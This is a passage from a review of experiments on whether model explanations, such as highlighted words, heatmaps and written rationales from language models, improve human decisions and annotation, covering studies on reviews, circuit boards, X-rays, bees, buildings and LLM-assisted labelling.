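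Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. Bansal and colleagues classified 409 written comments. In 138 of them, people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 mentioned checking the model's reasoning. Another 29 said they had used the highlighted words to skim the review. Skimming saves time, but someone who reads only the highlighted words is unlikely to notice what the model missed.

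Timing may have contributed, because participants saw the label and the highlighted words before forming their own opinion, and people tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see. Bansal and colleagues also cite psychological research in which hearing an explanation made people more likely to agree with a claim, even when the explanation was wrong. Participants may also have felt that checking an explanation took more effort than it was worth, a possibility that later experiments tested directly.

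The explanations prepared by hand were also not based on how the model reached its answers. On the LSAT, the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every answer, and participants saw the one that matched the model's choice. This argument was plausible, but it could not reveal faults in the model's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues included hand-picked phrases in the review tasks as an upper limit on the quality of explanations, but these phrases are better understood as an upper limit on how convincing an explanation can be. Their failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence about explanations that accurately show why a model went wrong.

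### Tables of facts about people

Two other experiments used tables instead of text. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who had no model, people who saw only the model's label, and people who saw the label with an explanation. They point out that without the label-only group, a benefit from the label could easily be mistaken for a benefit from the explanation.

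Three hundred crowd workers took part, 50 in each of six groups. Half the groups judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using data from COMPAS, an American system for scoring defendants' risk. The other half judged from census data whether a person's income was high or low. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was correct. The explanation was a rule listing the facts that were sufficient for the model's label, so changing the other facts would not change the label.

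On the census data, where the model was right about 84% of the time, seeing its label made people more accurate. Adding the rule made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending data, where the model was right about 69% of the time and unaided people 63.7%, neither the label nor the rule produced a significant change. The label therefore helped only where the model was more accurate, as one would expect if people benefited mainly by agreeing with it.

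Of the 200 participants who saw the model's labels, only 14 were more accurate than the model on their own set of cases. Thirteen of these were in the reoffending task, ten without the rule and three with it. This difference may mean that the rule made people less independent, but the numbers are small, and over 50 cases a few people will beat a slightly better model by luck.

Alufaisan and colleagues also found that people agreed with the model more often when it was right, and concluded that people had some ability to recognise its mistakes. This doesn't follow, because people who ignored the model could show the same pattern. With two possible answers, someone who never looked at the model's label but was right 65% of the time, whether or not the model was right, would agree with 65% of its right labels and 35% of its wrong ones.

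*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. The researchers picked cases evenly across levels of model confidence, which lowered the model's accuracy to 75%. People alone were about 65% accurate.

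Showing people the model's confidence scores affected when they deferred to it. Those who saw the scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Those who didn't see them switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. However, seeing the scores didn't make the final answers more accurate. When the model's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so there was little to gain from switching. When its confidence was low, people were still less accurate than the model, so keeping their own answers didn't help, and routing these cases to people would be limited for the same reason.

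In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar for each fact in the table, showing how far it had pushed the model towards a higher or lower income. The bars had no effect on when people switched to the model's answer, and accuracy was no higher than with the label alone. When the model's confidence was low, the bars nearly cancelled out, which a careful reader could have noticed. But the researchers suspect that people looked only at whether the longest bars made sense. The bar for marital status was often the longest, and marital status is a sensible reason for predicting a high income whether the model is confident or not.

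### How much the missing benefit can tell us

An experiment may find no benefit from explanations because there is none or because the benefit is too small for it to detect. The comparison between bars and confidence scores had nine people per condition, so it could have missed a large effect on accuracy. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 per group and planned to detect medium-sized effects. In their reoffending task, individual scores varied enough to leave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a real gain of two or three points, which would matter to a website with millions of posts.

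The estimate from the beer reviews is much more precise, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way, because each group had about 100 people and their scores varied less. The group with highlighted words scored about one point lower, so an average gain of more than a point is unlikely on those reviews. But everyone labelled the same 50 reviews, eight of which the model had labelled wrongly. Recruiting more people would make the estimate for those eight mistakes more precise without showing what would happen with other mistakes, and the book reviews suggest that the kind of mistake matters.

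The participants were crowd workers, and some may not have been trying. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked how people had made their decisions, a quarter of those who saw the model's labels left the answer blank or wrote something the researchers could not interpret. Across the experiment, people who gave such answers scored close to chance. Participants who don't read an explanation cannot benefit from it, so including them makes any real effect look smaller. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by testing participants before the task and removing those who answered implausibly fast, and they still found no benefit.

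In the tasks with tables, an explanation can fail to expose a mistake even to an attentive participant. Whether a defendant reoffends depends on much that is not in the table, so a prediction can be well supported by the table and still be wrong. The explanation then gives a person no grounds to overrule the label. Explanations are more likely to expose mistakes when the item itself contains the answer, as a beer review does, and the model has misread it.

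Whether an explanation helps may also depend on how well people know the subject. Crowd workers can tell whether a highlighted word sounds positive, but may not know whether a pattern in census data is suspicious. Bansal and colleagues mention doctors who could read all the rules of a medical model. The doctors noticed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected that it had learned a misleading pattern from the data. They knew enough medicine to recognise a bad reason, although they were inspecting the whole model rather than deciding whether to accept its label for one patient. Some experiments with images have found that explanations improve accuracy, so the results for highlighted words and tables may not hold for every kind of labelling.

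## Heatmaps and descriptions in experiments on images

An inspector who sees only a quality score of 62 for a circuit board knows that the board may be defective, but not where to look. A heatmap marks the place, so she can check whether the component there is missing, damaged or sound. Someone judging a defendant from a table of facts cannot make a comparable check, which is one reason to expect explanations to help more with images.

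### How software makes a heatmap

The simplest method resembles deleting words from a post. The software covers one patch of a photograph with a grey square, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the photograph's label falls. It repeats this for every patch and colours each one according to the size of the fall.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) used two other methods, one for circuit boards and one for chest X-rays. Its experiments provide some of the strongest evidence that explanations can improve accuracy.

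The circuit-board model was trained on photographs of 200 defect-free boards. It compares a new photograph with these and converts the similarity into a score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggests a defect. The heatmap comes from the same comparison and shows pixels that closely match a defect-free board in blue and pixels that differ in yellow, orange or red.

For the X-rays, Senoner and colleagues used a neural network that had learned from 224,316 images, together with a method called Grad-CAM. Inside such a network, each layer produces a set of coarse maps, and each map records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM adds up the maps from a late layer, giving more weight to those that raise the network's score for a lung lesion:

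heat at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

A₁ is the strength of the first pattern at that position, and α₁ is how much the lesion score rises on average as that pattern gets stronger. The software then stretches the result over the X-ray.

Red therefore means different things in the two experiments. On a circuit board, it marks where the board looks different from a sound one, which is close to being evidence about the board itself. On an X-ray, it marks a region that raised the network's lesion score. A radiologist can examine the region but can't tell from the colour whether the network responded to a lesion or to something harmless, such as a blood vessel.

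Senoner and colleagues also made heatmaps with two other methods for the eight X-rays on which the network predicted a lesion. The average correlation with the Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.92 for one method and 0.63 for the other. This suggests that the coloured regions are not specific to Grad-CAM. It is not evidence that the regions contain lesions, and three of the eight X-rays had no lesions.

### Circuit boards

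The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defective board. All the workers saw the model's score and a reference photograph of a board without defects, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heatmap. The results cover 48 workers and 9,600 decisions.

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time, so Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The table also includes their second experiment, in which 113 American radiologists made 5,650 decisions about chest X-rays. The last column gives ordinary accuracy, calculated from the other figures.

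| Group | People | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels overruled | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards, score only | 22 | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Boards, score and heatmap | 26 | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Boards, model alone | – | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – | 97.5% |
| X-rays, score only | 61 | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% | 70.9% |
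| X-rays, score and heatmap | 52 | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 79.0% |
| X-rays, model alone | – | 82.2% | 71.4% | – | – | 90.0% |

On the circuit boards, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps took no longer to decide. Senoner and colleagues excluded eight people, mostly for running out of time, and six of the eight were in the group without heatmaps. The gain was similar, at 8.1 points, when they included everyone.

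The heatmaps led workers to accept more of the model's correct labels and overrule more of its wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct labels more often, which gained each worker about ten boards on average. Overruling more wrong labels gained only about half a board, because the model was wrong about just five of the 200 boards.

The model gave 195 right labels and five wrong ones, so to beat it, a worker has to reject wrong labels at more than 39 times the rate at which she rejects right ones. These rates cover all the boards because nobody recorded what the workers answered before seeing the score. The ratio was about 13 for workers with the score alone and about 70 for workers with heatmaps.

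The workers with heatmaps narrowly beat the model. Their balanced accuracy was 0.7 points higher on average, and 19 of the 26 did better than the model. In ordinary accuracy, their lead was about two boards in 200. They found no more defects than the model, because they caught nearly all of the defects it had missed but approved about as many defective boards that it had correctly flagged. Their lead came from approving sound boards that the model had wrongly flagged, so a factory that cares mainly about missed defects would have gained little by adding the workers.

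Complementarity is likely, but it is unconfirmed because no group of factory workers inspected the boards without the model. Workers who saw the score reached only 88.6%, so unaided workers would probably have done worse than the pair.

Two features of the design may have made the heatmaps look more useful as explanations than they were. First, nobody told the workers how accurate the model was. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, stating the model's accuracy helped slightly more than shading the important words. Factory workers might also have rejected fewer of the model's correct labels without a heatmap if they had known that it labelled 97.5% of boards correctly.

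Second, the heatmap may have contained more information than the score. Senoner and colleagues describe the two as equally informative from the model's side, because both groups saw the same scores. But the score summarises the whole photograph. One wrong component on an otherwise sound board could leave the score above 90 and still produce a bright spot on the heatmap. A worker who spotted the defect this way would have benefited from better evidence about the board, whether or not she understood the model. The factory would still gain, but the result would be weaker evidence about explanations in general.

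Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with 430 crowd workers, this time including a group with no model. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for people alone, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The heatmap also raised the share of the model's wrong labels that people overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%. The model improved on people's unaided accuracy, which is augmentation, but there was no complementarity because the model alone reached 95.6%.

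### Chest X-rays

The radiologists judged whether each of 50 X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, and seven did. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without them, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 X-rays without lesions.

The heatmaps did not help the radiologists catch the network's mistakes. The radiologists overruled 50.8% of its wrong labels with heatmaps and 57.7% without. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, which amounts to a third of an X-ray per radiologist, so it may be chance. But the overall pattern resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted beer reviews, where people accepted more of the model's labels whether or not they were right. Here, accepting more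 labels improved accuracy because the network labelled 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly.

With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the network's, but their ordinary accuracy was 11 points lower. Balanced accuracy gives one X-ray with a lesion as much weight as six without. The radiologists found about 6.3 of the seven lesions and raised about ten false alarms, while the network found five and raised three.

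A hospital might well accept seven extra false alarms to find one more lesion, since a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary CT scan. That judgement depends on how harmful each error is, though, and the network alone did better on joint accuracy. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in routine work, where about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule. At the same false-alarm rate, radiologists would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every nodule they found.

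An earlier experiment with clinicians, reported by Jabbour and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), produced a smaller gain. According to Senoner and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the model's output alone. The clinicians also saw output from a deliberately biased model, and Senoner and colleagues suggest that this made them trust the explanations less, which would account for the smaller gain. That may be the reason, but the two experiments also used different diagnoses, models and clinicians. The 1.5-point gain also does not show whether explanations helped anyone recognise the biased model, which is the harder test for an explanation.

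### Wild bees

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 crowd workers to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. One species has an orange, furry thorax and a shiny brown abdomen. In another, both parts are brown, and in the third, both are orange and furry. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with a model's help, and then ten more alone. Half of the photographs in each set were hard for the model, meaning it gave the correct species a probability below 80%.

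During the assisted part, one group of 200 saw only the model's label and another saw the label with a confidence score. The other four groups saw the label, the score and an explanation. For two of these groups, the explanation was a set of small image patches representing features that the model might use, marked green if they were relevant to its label and red if they were not. For the other two, it was three similar photographs from the training data.

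The model's help raised accuracy in all six groups, but the groups with explanations were not significantly more accurate than those without. Participants also learned little about bees from the explanations, since they were no more accurate when they went back to working alone than at the start.

The kind of explanation did seem to matter when the model was wrong:

| What participants saw | Wrong labels accepted |
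|---|---|
| Label | 47% |
| Label and confidence | 52% |
| Label, confidence and image patches | 45% and 48% |
| Label, confidence and similar photographs | 63% and 69% |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that people copied the model's wrong labels more often when they saw explanations. Their figures support this only when the explanations were similar photographs, and they report no significance test for the differences. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people who saw similar photographs presumably also accepted more of the model's right labels.

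Similar photographs had the opposite effect in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, perhaps because the mistakes there were easy to see. When a model mistakes one bee species for another, it can usually find three photographs of the wrong species that look much like the bee, and a beginner will probably take the resemblance as confirmation.

### Explanations that are themselves wrong

A model can give the right label and a wrong reason for it, which matters more now that language models write explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wrong explanations on 160 people who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person labelled six photographs alone, 12 with one of four kinds of help, and six more alone, then described each style in their own words.

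GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. The labels were always correct.

| Help with the 12 photographs | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
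| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While people had help, those given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than those given correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly less accurate than those who saw only the label. Every label was right, so each mistake meant someone had rejected a correct label. Although an explanation that makes no sense can help people spot a wrong label, it can also lead them to reject a right one.

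Spitzer and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that incorrect explanations impair people's later work without help. In that later work, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). They scored only two points lower than people who had seen the label alone, and they did better than they had before receiving any help.

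Accuracy fell sharply once the help was gone, but it fell by almost the same amount for people who had seen only the label, 22.5 points compared with 22.7. Losing access to correct labels is enough to explain a drop of that size.

The descriptions provide better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with two human graders' grades. People may therefore have absorbed some false ideas about architecture without labelling measurably worse, though six photographs per person is a crude test of labelling.

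In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues also varied whether the label was correct. Their participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's label and a one-sentence explanation. Each person saw three birds for every combination of right or wrong label and right or wrong explanation. In one example, the model correctly labelled a cerulean warbler, but the explanation wrongly described a small bird with a white belly and a grey head.

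Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it described the species the model had named. So when the label is wrong, a correct explanation describes a different species from the one in the photograph. If the model calls some other bird an American goldfinch and the explanation mentions yellow plumage, a person who sees that the bird isn't yellow has reason to reject the label. But if the two species look alike, the description will probably fit both.

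Spitzer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds into relying on the model when they should not have, or not relying on it when they should have. All participants saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better with the label alone. The researchers also chose the photographs so that half of the model's labels were wrong, although it was right on 86% of the photographs they chose from. People may be unusually suspicious of a model that errs so often.

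### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people could check, how much they knew, and how accurate the model was. This table compares those in which some people saw an explanation and others saw only the label or score:

| Experiment | What people could check | Participants | Model's accuracy | Effect of explanation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, boards | marked spot, against a sound board | factory workers | 97.5% | +7.7 points (balanced) |
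| Senoner and colleagues, boards repeated | marked spot, against a sound board | crowd workers | 97.5% | +6.3 points (balanced) |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | marked region, with no reference image | radiologists | 90% | +4.7 points (balanced) |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, bees | resemblance to patches or photographs | crowd workers | half the photographs hard for the model | not significant |
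| Spitzer and colleagues, buildings | features named in a correct explanation | crowd workers | 100% | +4.6 points, no test reported |

Heatmaps seem most likely to have helped with circuit boards because workers could check them. Boards without defects look much alike, so a worker who sees a red spot can compare it with the reference photograph and tell in seconds whether it marks a defect. Healthy lungs vary from patient to patient, and a radiologist who looks at a red region still has to decide whether it shows a lesion. This would explain why heatmaps helped people overrule wrong labels on the boards but not on the X-rays. However, it is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied only whether people could verify the heatmap.

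The evidence on expertise is a little more direct, because factory workers and crowd workers inspected the same boards. Heatmaps helped both groups, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the gains may be equal. The groups also differed in pay and surroundings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise. Still, it suggests that non-experts can use explanations too, at least where a reference photograph supplies the necessary knowledge. The radiologists had 13.5 years of experience on average and overruled only about half of the wrong labels. Subject knowledge may matter more for written explanations, which a beginner cannot easily check. The bird experiment tested this within a single study by first giving participants an identification quiz.

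No experiment in the table varied the model's accuracy, but the X-ray results suggest how much it matters. Heatmaps made radiologists accept 9.7 percentage points more of the right labels and overrule 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones. With a network that is right 90% of the time, this raises ordinary accuracy by eight points. If the network were right only 70% of the time and the two rates stayed the same, the gain would be less than five points. The rates would probably change, though, since radiologists might notice that the network was worse and trust it less.

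*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of clinical research more broadly, also describes both positive and negative effects of showing clinicians explanations or the model's uncertainty. It counts 87 studies that compared people with and without a model's help, of which 76 reported positive results. Those comparisons can establish only augmentation, meaning that people do better with the model's help than without it.

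## Annotators who see a language model's labels and reasons

The classifiers in the experiments on reviews, circuit boards and bees each performed one task, whereas a general language model can label almost any text from a written description of the categories. It can also write a paragraph of reasons for each label. In many projects, a model now labels the text first and people then review the labels. The categories are often open to interpretation, such as the moral message of a tweet, so it is hard to tell whether the review has made the labels more accurate.

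### Labels without reasons

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this kind of review in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowd workers who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotations from small-group conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community support. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels to a quotation, or none. One label was for mentions of family or friends as a motive for vaccination, and another was for mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

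A control group saw only the quotations. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4, without reasons. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted on the answer form.

In the control group, the majority independently chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. In the groups that saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The gap remained when Schroeder and colleagues required more annotators to agree:

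| Annotators who had to choose the label | GPT-4's labels confirmed without suggestions | GPT-4's labels confirmed with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Naming an AI as the source evidently did not deter people, since the majority confirmed at least 81% of GPT-4's labels in every assisted group. Annotators most often agreed unanimously with GPT-4 when the labels were already highlighted. The majority confirmed fewer of the suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 (65%).

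GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the extra time may be because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues mixed in test questions to check whether people still understood the task, and found no significant difference in failures between the groups. However, they had chosen questions on which nearly all annotators in an earlier trial agreed. Passing them is a sign that someone was paying attention, but it doesn't show that they would reject a doubtful suggestion.

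### Grading a model against labels it suggested

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 applies rare labels to these quotations. The control group's majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotations, so a model that never used it would be right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model also applied.

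F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has a certain label on 10 quotations and the model uses it on 20, with 6 quotations in common, precision is 0.30, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.40. If the annotators had seen the model's suggestions, kept their original 10 labels and accepted 8 more from the model, the reference would have the label on 18 quotations, 14 of which would match the model's. Precision would rise to 0.70, recall to 0.78 and F1 to 0.74, although the model's output would be the same.

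Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The higher scores are circular because each model was graded against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

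F1 scores rose most where people and GPT-4 had originally disagreed. The score for "health education and support" went from 0.20 to 0.76, while the score for discussion of the future after the pandemic was 0.81 both times. A team that used the assisted labels would therefore fail to notice the categories in which the model departs from human judgement.

The same labels might also inflate other models' scores. Llama scored 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference, compared with 0.44 when they used the control group's. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so labels influenced by one would probably raise the other's score too.

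These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The control group's majority is only a baseline, and agreement among annotators in an earlier trial was low to moderate. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily forget one, and GPT-4's list may have reminded people of labels that applied. The community workers who wrote the categories had also labelled quotations from these conversations. Their labels might have helped settle the question, but the experiment compared crowd workers only with other crowd workers.

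### Adding written reasons

In three small studies, annotators also read the model's reasons. *Closing the Loop*, the study of sponsored posts, had 11 volunteers, four of them legal experts, label 200 Instagram captions. Some volunteers saw key phrases that GPT-3.5 had picked out and a short argument it had written, for example that a post contained a discount code and a link to a platform for paid partnerships. The screen did not state GPT-3.5's label, but the argument usually revealed it.

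The annotators' majority label matched GPT-3.5's on 85.5% of posts without explanations and 90.5% with them. Among the legal experts, agreement with GPT-3.5 rose from 77.5% to 92%. But different experts labelled with and without explanations, and each group had only two, so one unusual expert could account for much of the change. Four annotators without legal training labelled the posts under both conditions, and their agreement with GPT-3.5 rose from 78.5% to 87%. The number of posts they called sponsored hardly changed, which suggests that they switched labels in both directions to follow the model.

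The researchers report that explanations improved accuracy, but they measured accuracy only on posts with a clear disclosure such as "#ad". It rose from 90.6% to 93.8% on these posts, a difference of about one post in 30. The other posts, including the undisclosed advertising that the project was meant to find, had no firm reference label.

In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), nine volunteers reviewed GPT-4o's analysis of 150 tweets about Covid vaccines. For each tweet, GPT-4o named a moral theme, such as fairness or oppression, and said who was acting and who was affected. The volunteers clicked "yes" if they thought the analysis was right and otherwise supplied their own.

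Islam and Goldwasser counted an analysis as accurate if most annotators approved it. They report 90.8% accuracy when annotators saw GPT-4o's explanations and 64.8% when annotators did not. The 26-point difference therefore measures how much more often people approved the labels when they saw explanations, not how often the labels were right.

The volunteers estimated that the explanations at least halved their working time, and said they made the task less tiring. However, Schroeder and colleagues timed annotators who saw labels without reasons and found that they were no faster.

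In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), twenty participants instead wrote instructions telling GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about Covid on a five-point scale. After seeing the resulting labels, they revised their instructions, doing so at least four times, and finally rated 50 tweets by hand. The aim was for the model to learn each person's view, so there was no single correct answer. Accuracy was the share of GPT-4o's ratings that matched the participant's own.

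Only two of the eight participants who read GPT-4o's explanations made their instructions more accurate, compared with seven of the 12 who worked without them. The groups were not fully random, because He and colleagues moved two people who chose not to use the explanations to the group without them. The people without explanations also rewrote their rules more extensively. Explanations may have made the existing labels seem reasonable enough to leave alone.

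Participants who read explanations also agreed more with one another in their ratings. He and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.33 with explanations and 0.19 without. They conclude that the explanations drew people towards the model's view, although kappa here measures agreement among participants, not their agreement with GPT-4o.

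The scoring offers some further support for the idea that explanations moved participants' opinions towards GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ratings under the first instructions matched 59% of the final hand ratings in the group with explanations and 51% in the group without. He and colleagues treat this difference as an initial advantage unrelated to the explanations, because participants wrote those instructions before reading any. But participants gave the hand ratings at the end of the session, so if the explanations had moved their opinions towards GPT-4o's, even the first instructions would look more accurate. With eight people in one group and 12 in the other, the difference could also be chance.

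### A bare verdict against a written rationale

A much larger experiment separated the effect of a model's verdict from the effect of its reasons. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Evaluators screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care and decided which met the minimum standard for the next round. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions.

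Each evaluator judged proposals under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4, or the verdict with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as GPT-4 recommended. The effect was strongest when GPT-4 recommended rejection, and evaluators followed its recommendations more often when they saw a rationale.

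*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives more detail on where the rationale mattered. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a factual criterion, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often people followed it. When the criterion was a matter of opinion, people followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. The figures are preliminary, but the pattern makes sense, because an evaluator can check a factual claim against the proposal but has little to check in a well-written opinion.

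A more hopeful result in the draft is that evaluators who clicked more while considering a factual reason for rejection were more likely to overrule GPT-4, particularly when they could read its rationale. They may have found mistakes by looking closely, or they may equally have looked closely because they already disagreed, and click counts don't show which. Boussioux said in *AI in the Driver’s Seat?*, a Foster School of Business interview about the study, that experts examined the suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them.

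Lane and colleagues judged the quality of the decisions against experts' in-depth evaluations of the proposals. By this standard, both groups with AI help did better than people alone. This is augmentation, since the comparison is with unaided people rather than with GPT-4 alone. People followed GPT-4's verdict more often when it came with a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with the verdict alone. The extra agreement therefore seems to have added about as many mistakes as it removed.

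Lane and colleagues also report signs that the rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential more often. They are cautious about this finding, and the 48 proposals can't have included many of that kind. Still, rejecting a strong proposal in the first round would be a more serious mistake than passing a weak one, because the weak one faces another review and the strong one may not get one.

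All of these findings depend on the experts whose judgments set the standard. Experts often disagree about new ideas, so the average score of a small panel may be unreliable. Suppose the scores of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3. The average scores of two panels of four would then have a correlation of only 0.63, and each panel would need ten experts to raise this to 0.81. Four experts would be enough to identify hopeless proposals but not to rank the promising ones reliably.

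Random disagreement of this kind probably didn't give the groups with AI help their advantage, because it affects all three groups' scores. It does make small differences harder to detect, so a modest benefit or harm from the rationales could have gone unnoticed. A shared preference would be a worse problem, because if experts and GPT-4 both mark down proposals that don't fit the usual criteria, some wrongful rejections will count as correct under the expert standard. Later success would be a better test, but according to the draft, the quality of creative work is often hard to measure even after someone has put the idea into practice.

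### How written reasons differ from heatmaps

A heatmap reflects the classifier's own calculations, so a red patch in an odd place can reveal a mistake. A language model generates its reasons like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the words so far. Once the text contains the label "fail", a likely continuation is an argument for failing the proposal, and that argument will usually read well whether or not the label is right.

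The order in which the model writes its label and explanation also matters. In Islam and Goldwasser's study, GPT-4o gave its label first, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. In *Closing the Loop*, GPT-3.5 picked out phrases and wrote its reasons before classifying the post, so the reasons could affect the label, but they could still leave out something else that affected it.

The reasons given for labels on the sponsored posts may have omitted the effect of an instruction. The researchers found that the GPT models labelled too few posts as sponsored, so they instructed GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" in uncertain cases. An annotator who read about a discount code and a brand name could not have known that this instruction might have determined the label. One could test for such an omission by removing the instruction and running the model again. If the label changed and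 the original reasons had not mentioned the instruction, those reasons were incomplete. The researchers did not run this test, but the studies in State over Tokens, mentioned earlier, found omissions of this kind.

Lane and colleagues likewise describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible narratives that give no real insight into how the model reached its verdict. They base this on how language models work, since their experiment measured the rationales' effect on people and not their faithfulness. The later version of the paper attributes people's agreement with GPT-4 partly to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria, and a rationale can have both qualities even when the verdict is wrong.

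Written reasons can also add things that are not in the item. One tweet in Islam and Goldwasser's study reported only that the Pentagon would require Covid vaccines for all troops by a certain date. GPT-4o labelled it as a moral message about authority and explained that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health. Islam and Goldwasser point out that the tweet expresses no moral judgement. The explanation added one to justify the label, and a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the tweet.

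Even so, an unfaithful explanation can be useful if it draws attention to something real. Annotators can check whether a caption contains a discount code, and the code is relevant however GPT-3.5 reached its label. When asked what had helped them, all eight annotators who saw explanations in *Closing the Loop* chose the key phrases, and only three chose the reasoning. The explanations may have helped them mainly by pointing to evidence. Fact-checking experiments have also shown people evidence without a verdict.

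### When agreement with the model is a mistake

In every study in this section, people's labels moved towards the model's or became more alike. This improves accuracy if the earlier differences were mistakes rather than different points of view. For example, annotators without explanations missed about one in ten of the posts with a clear advertising disclosure. A model that points to the disclosure hashtag corrects this kind of mistake.

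When a model applies a category in its own way, annotators who see its labels may adopt the same reading. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, "basing decisions on data" was the least common internal motive for vaccination in the control group, with 4 quotations. Among people who saw GPT-4's list of suggestions, it had 19 quotations and tied for second place. A health department reading the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics. But if GPT-4 had applied the label to any speaker who mentioned a fact, the 15 additional quotations would reflect a misunderstanding that the annotators had adopted, and their agreement would make it look well founded.

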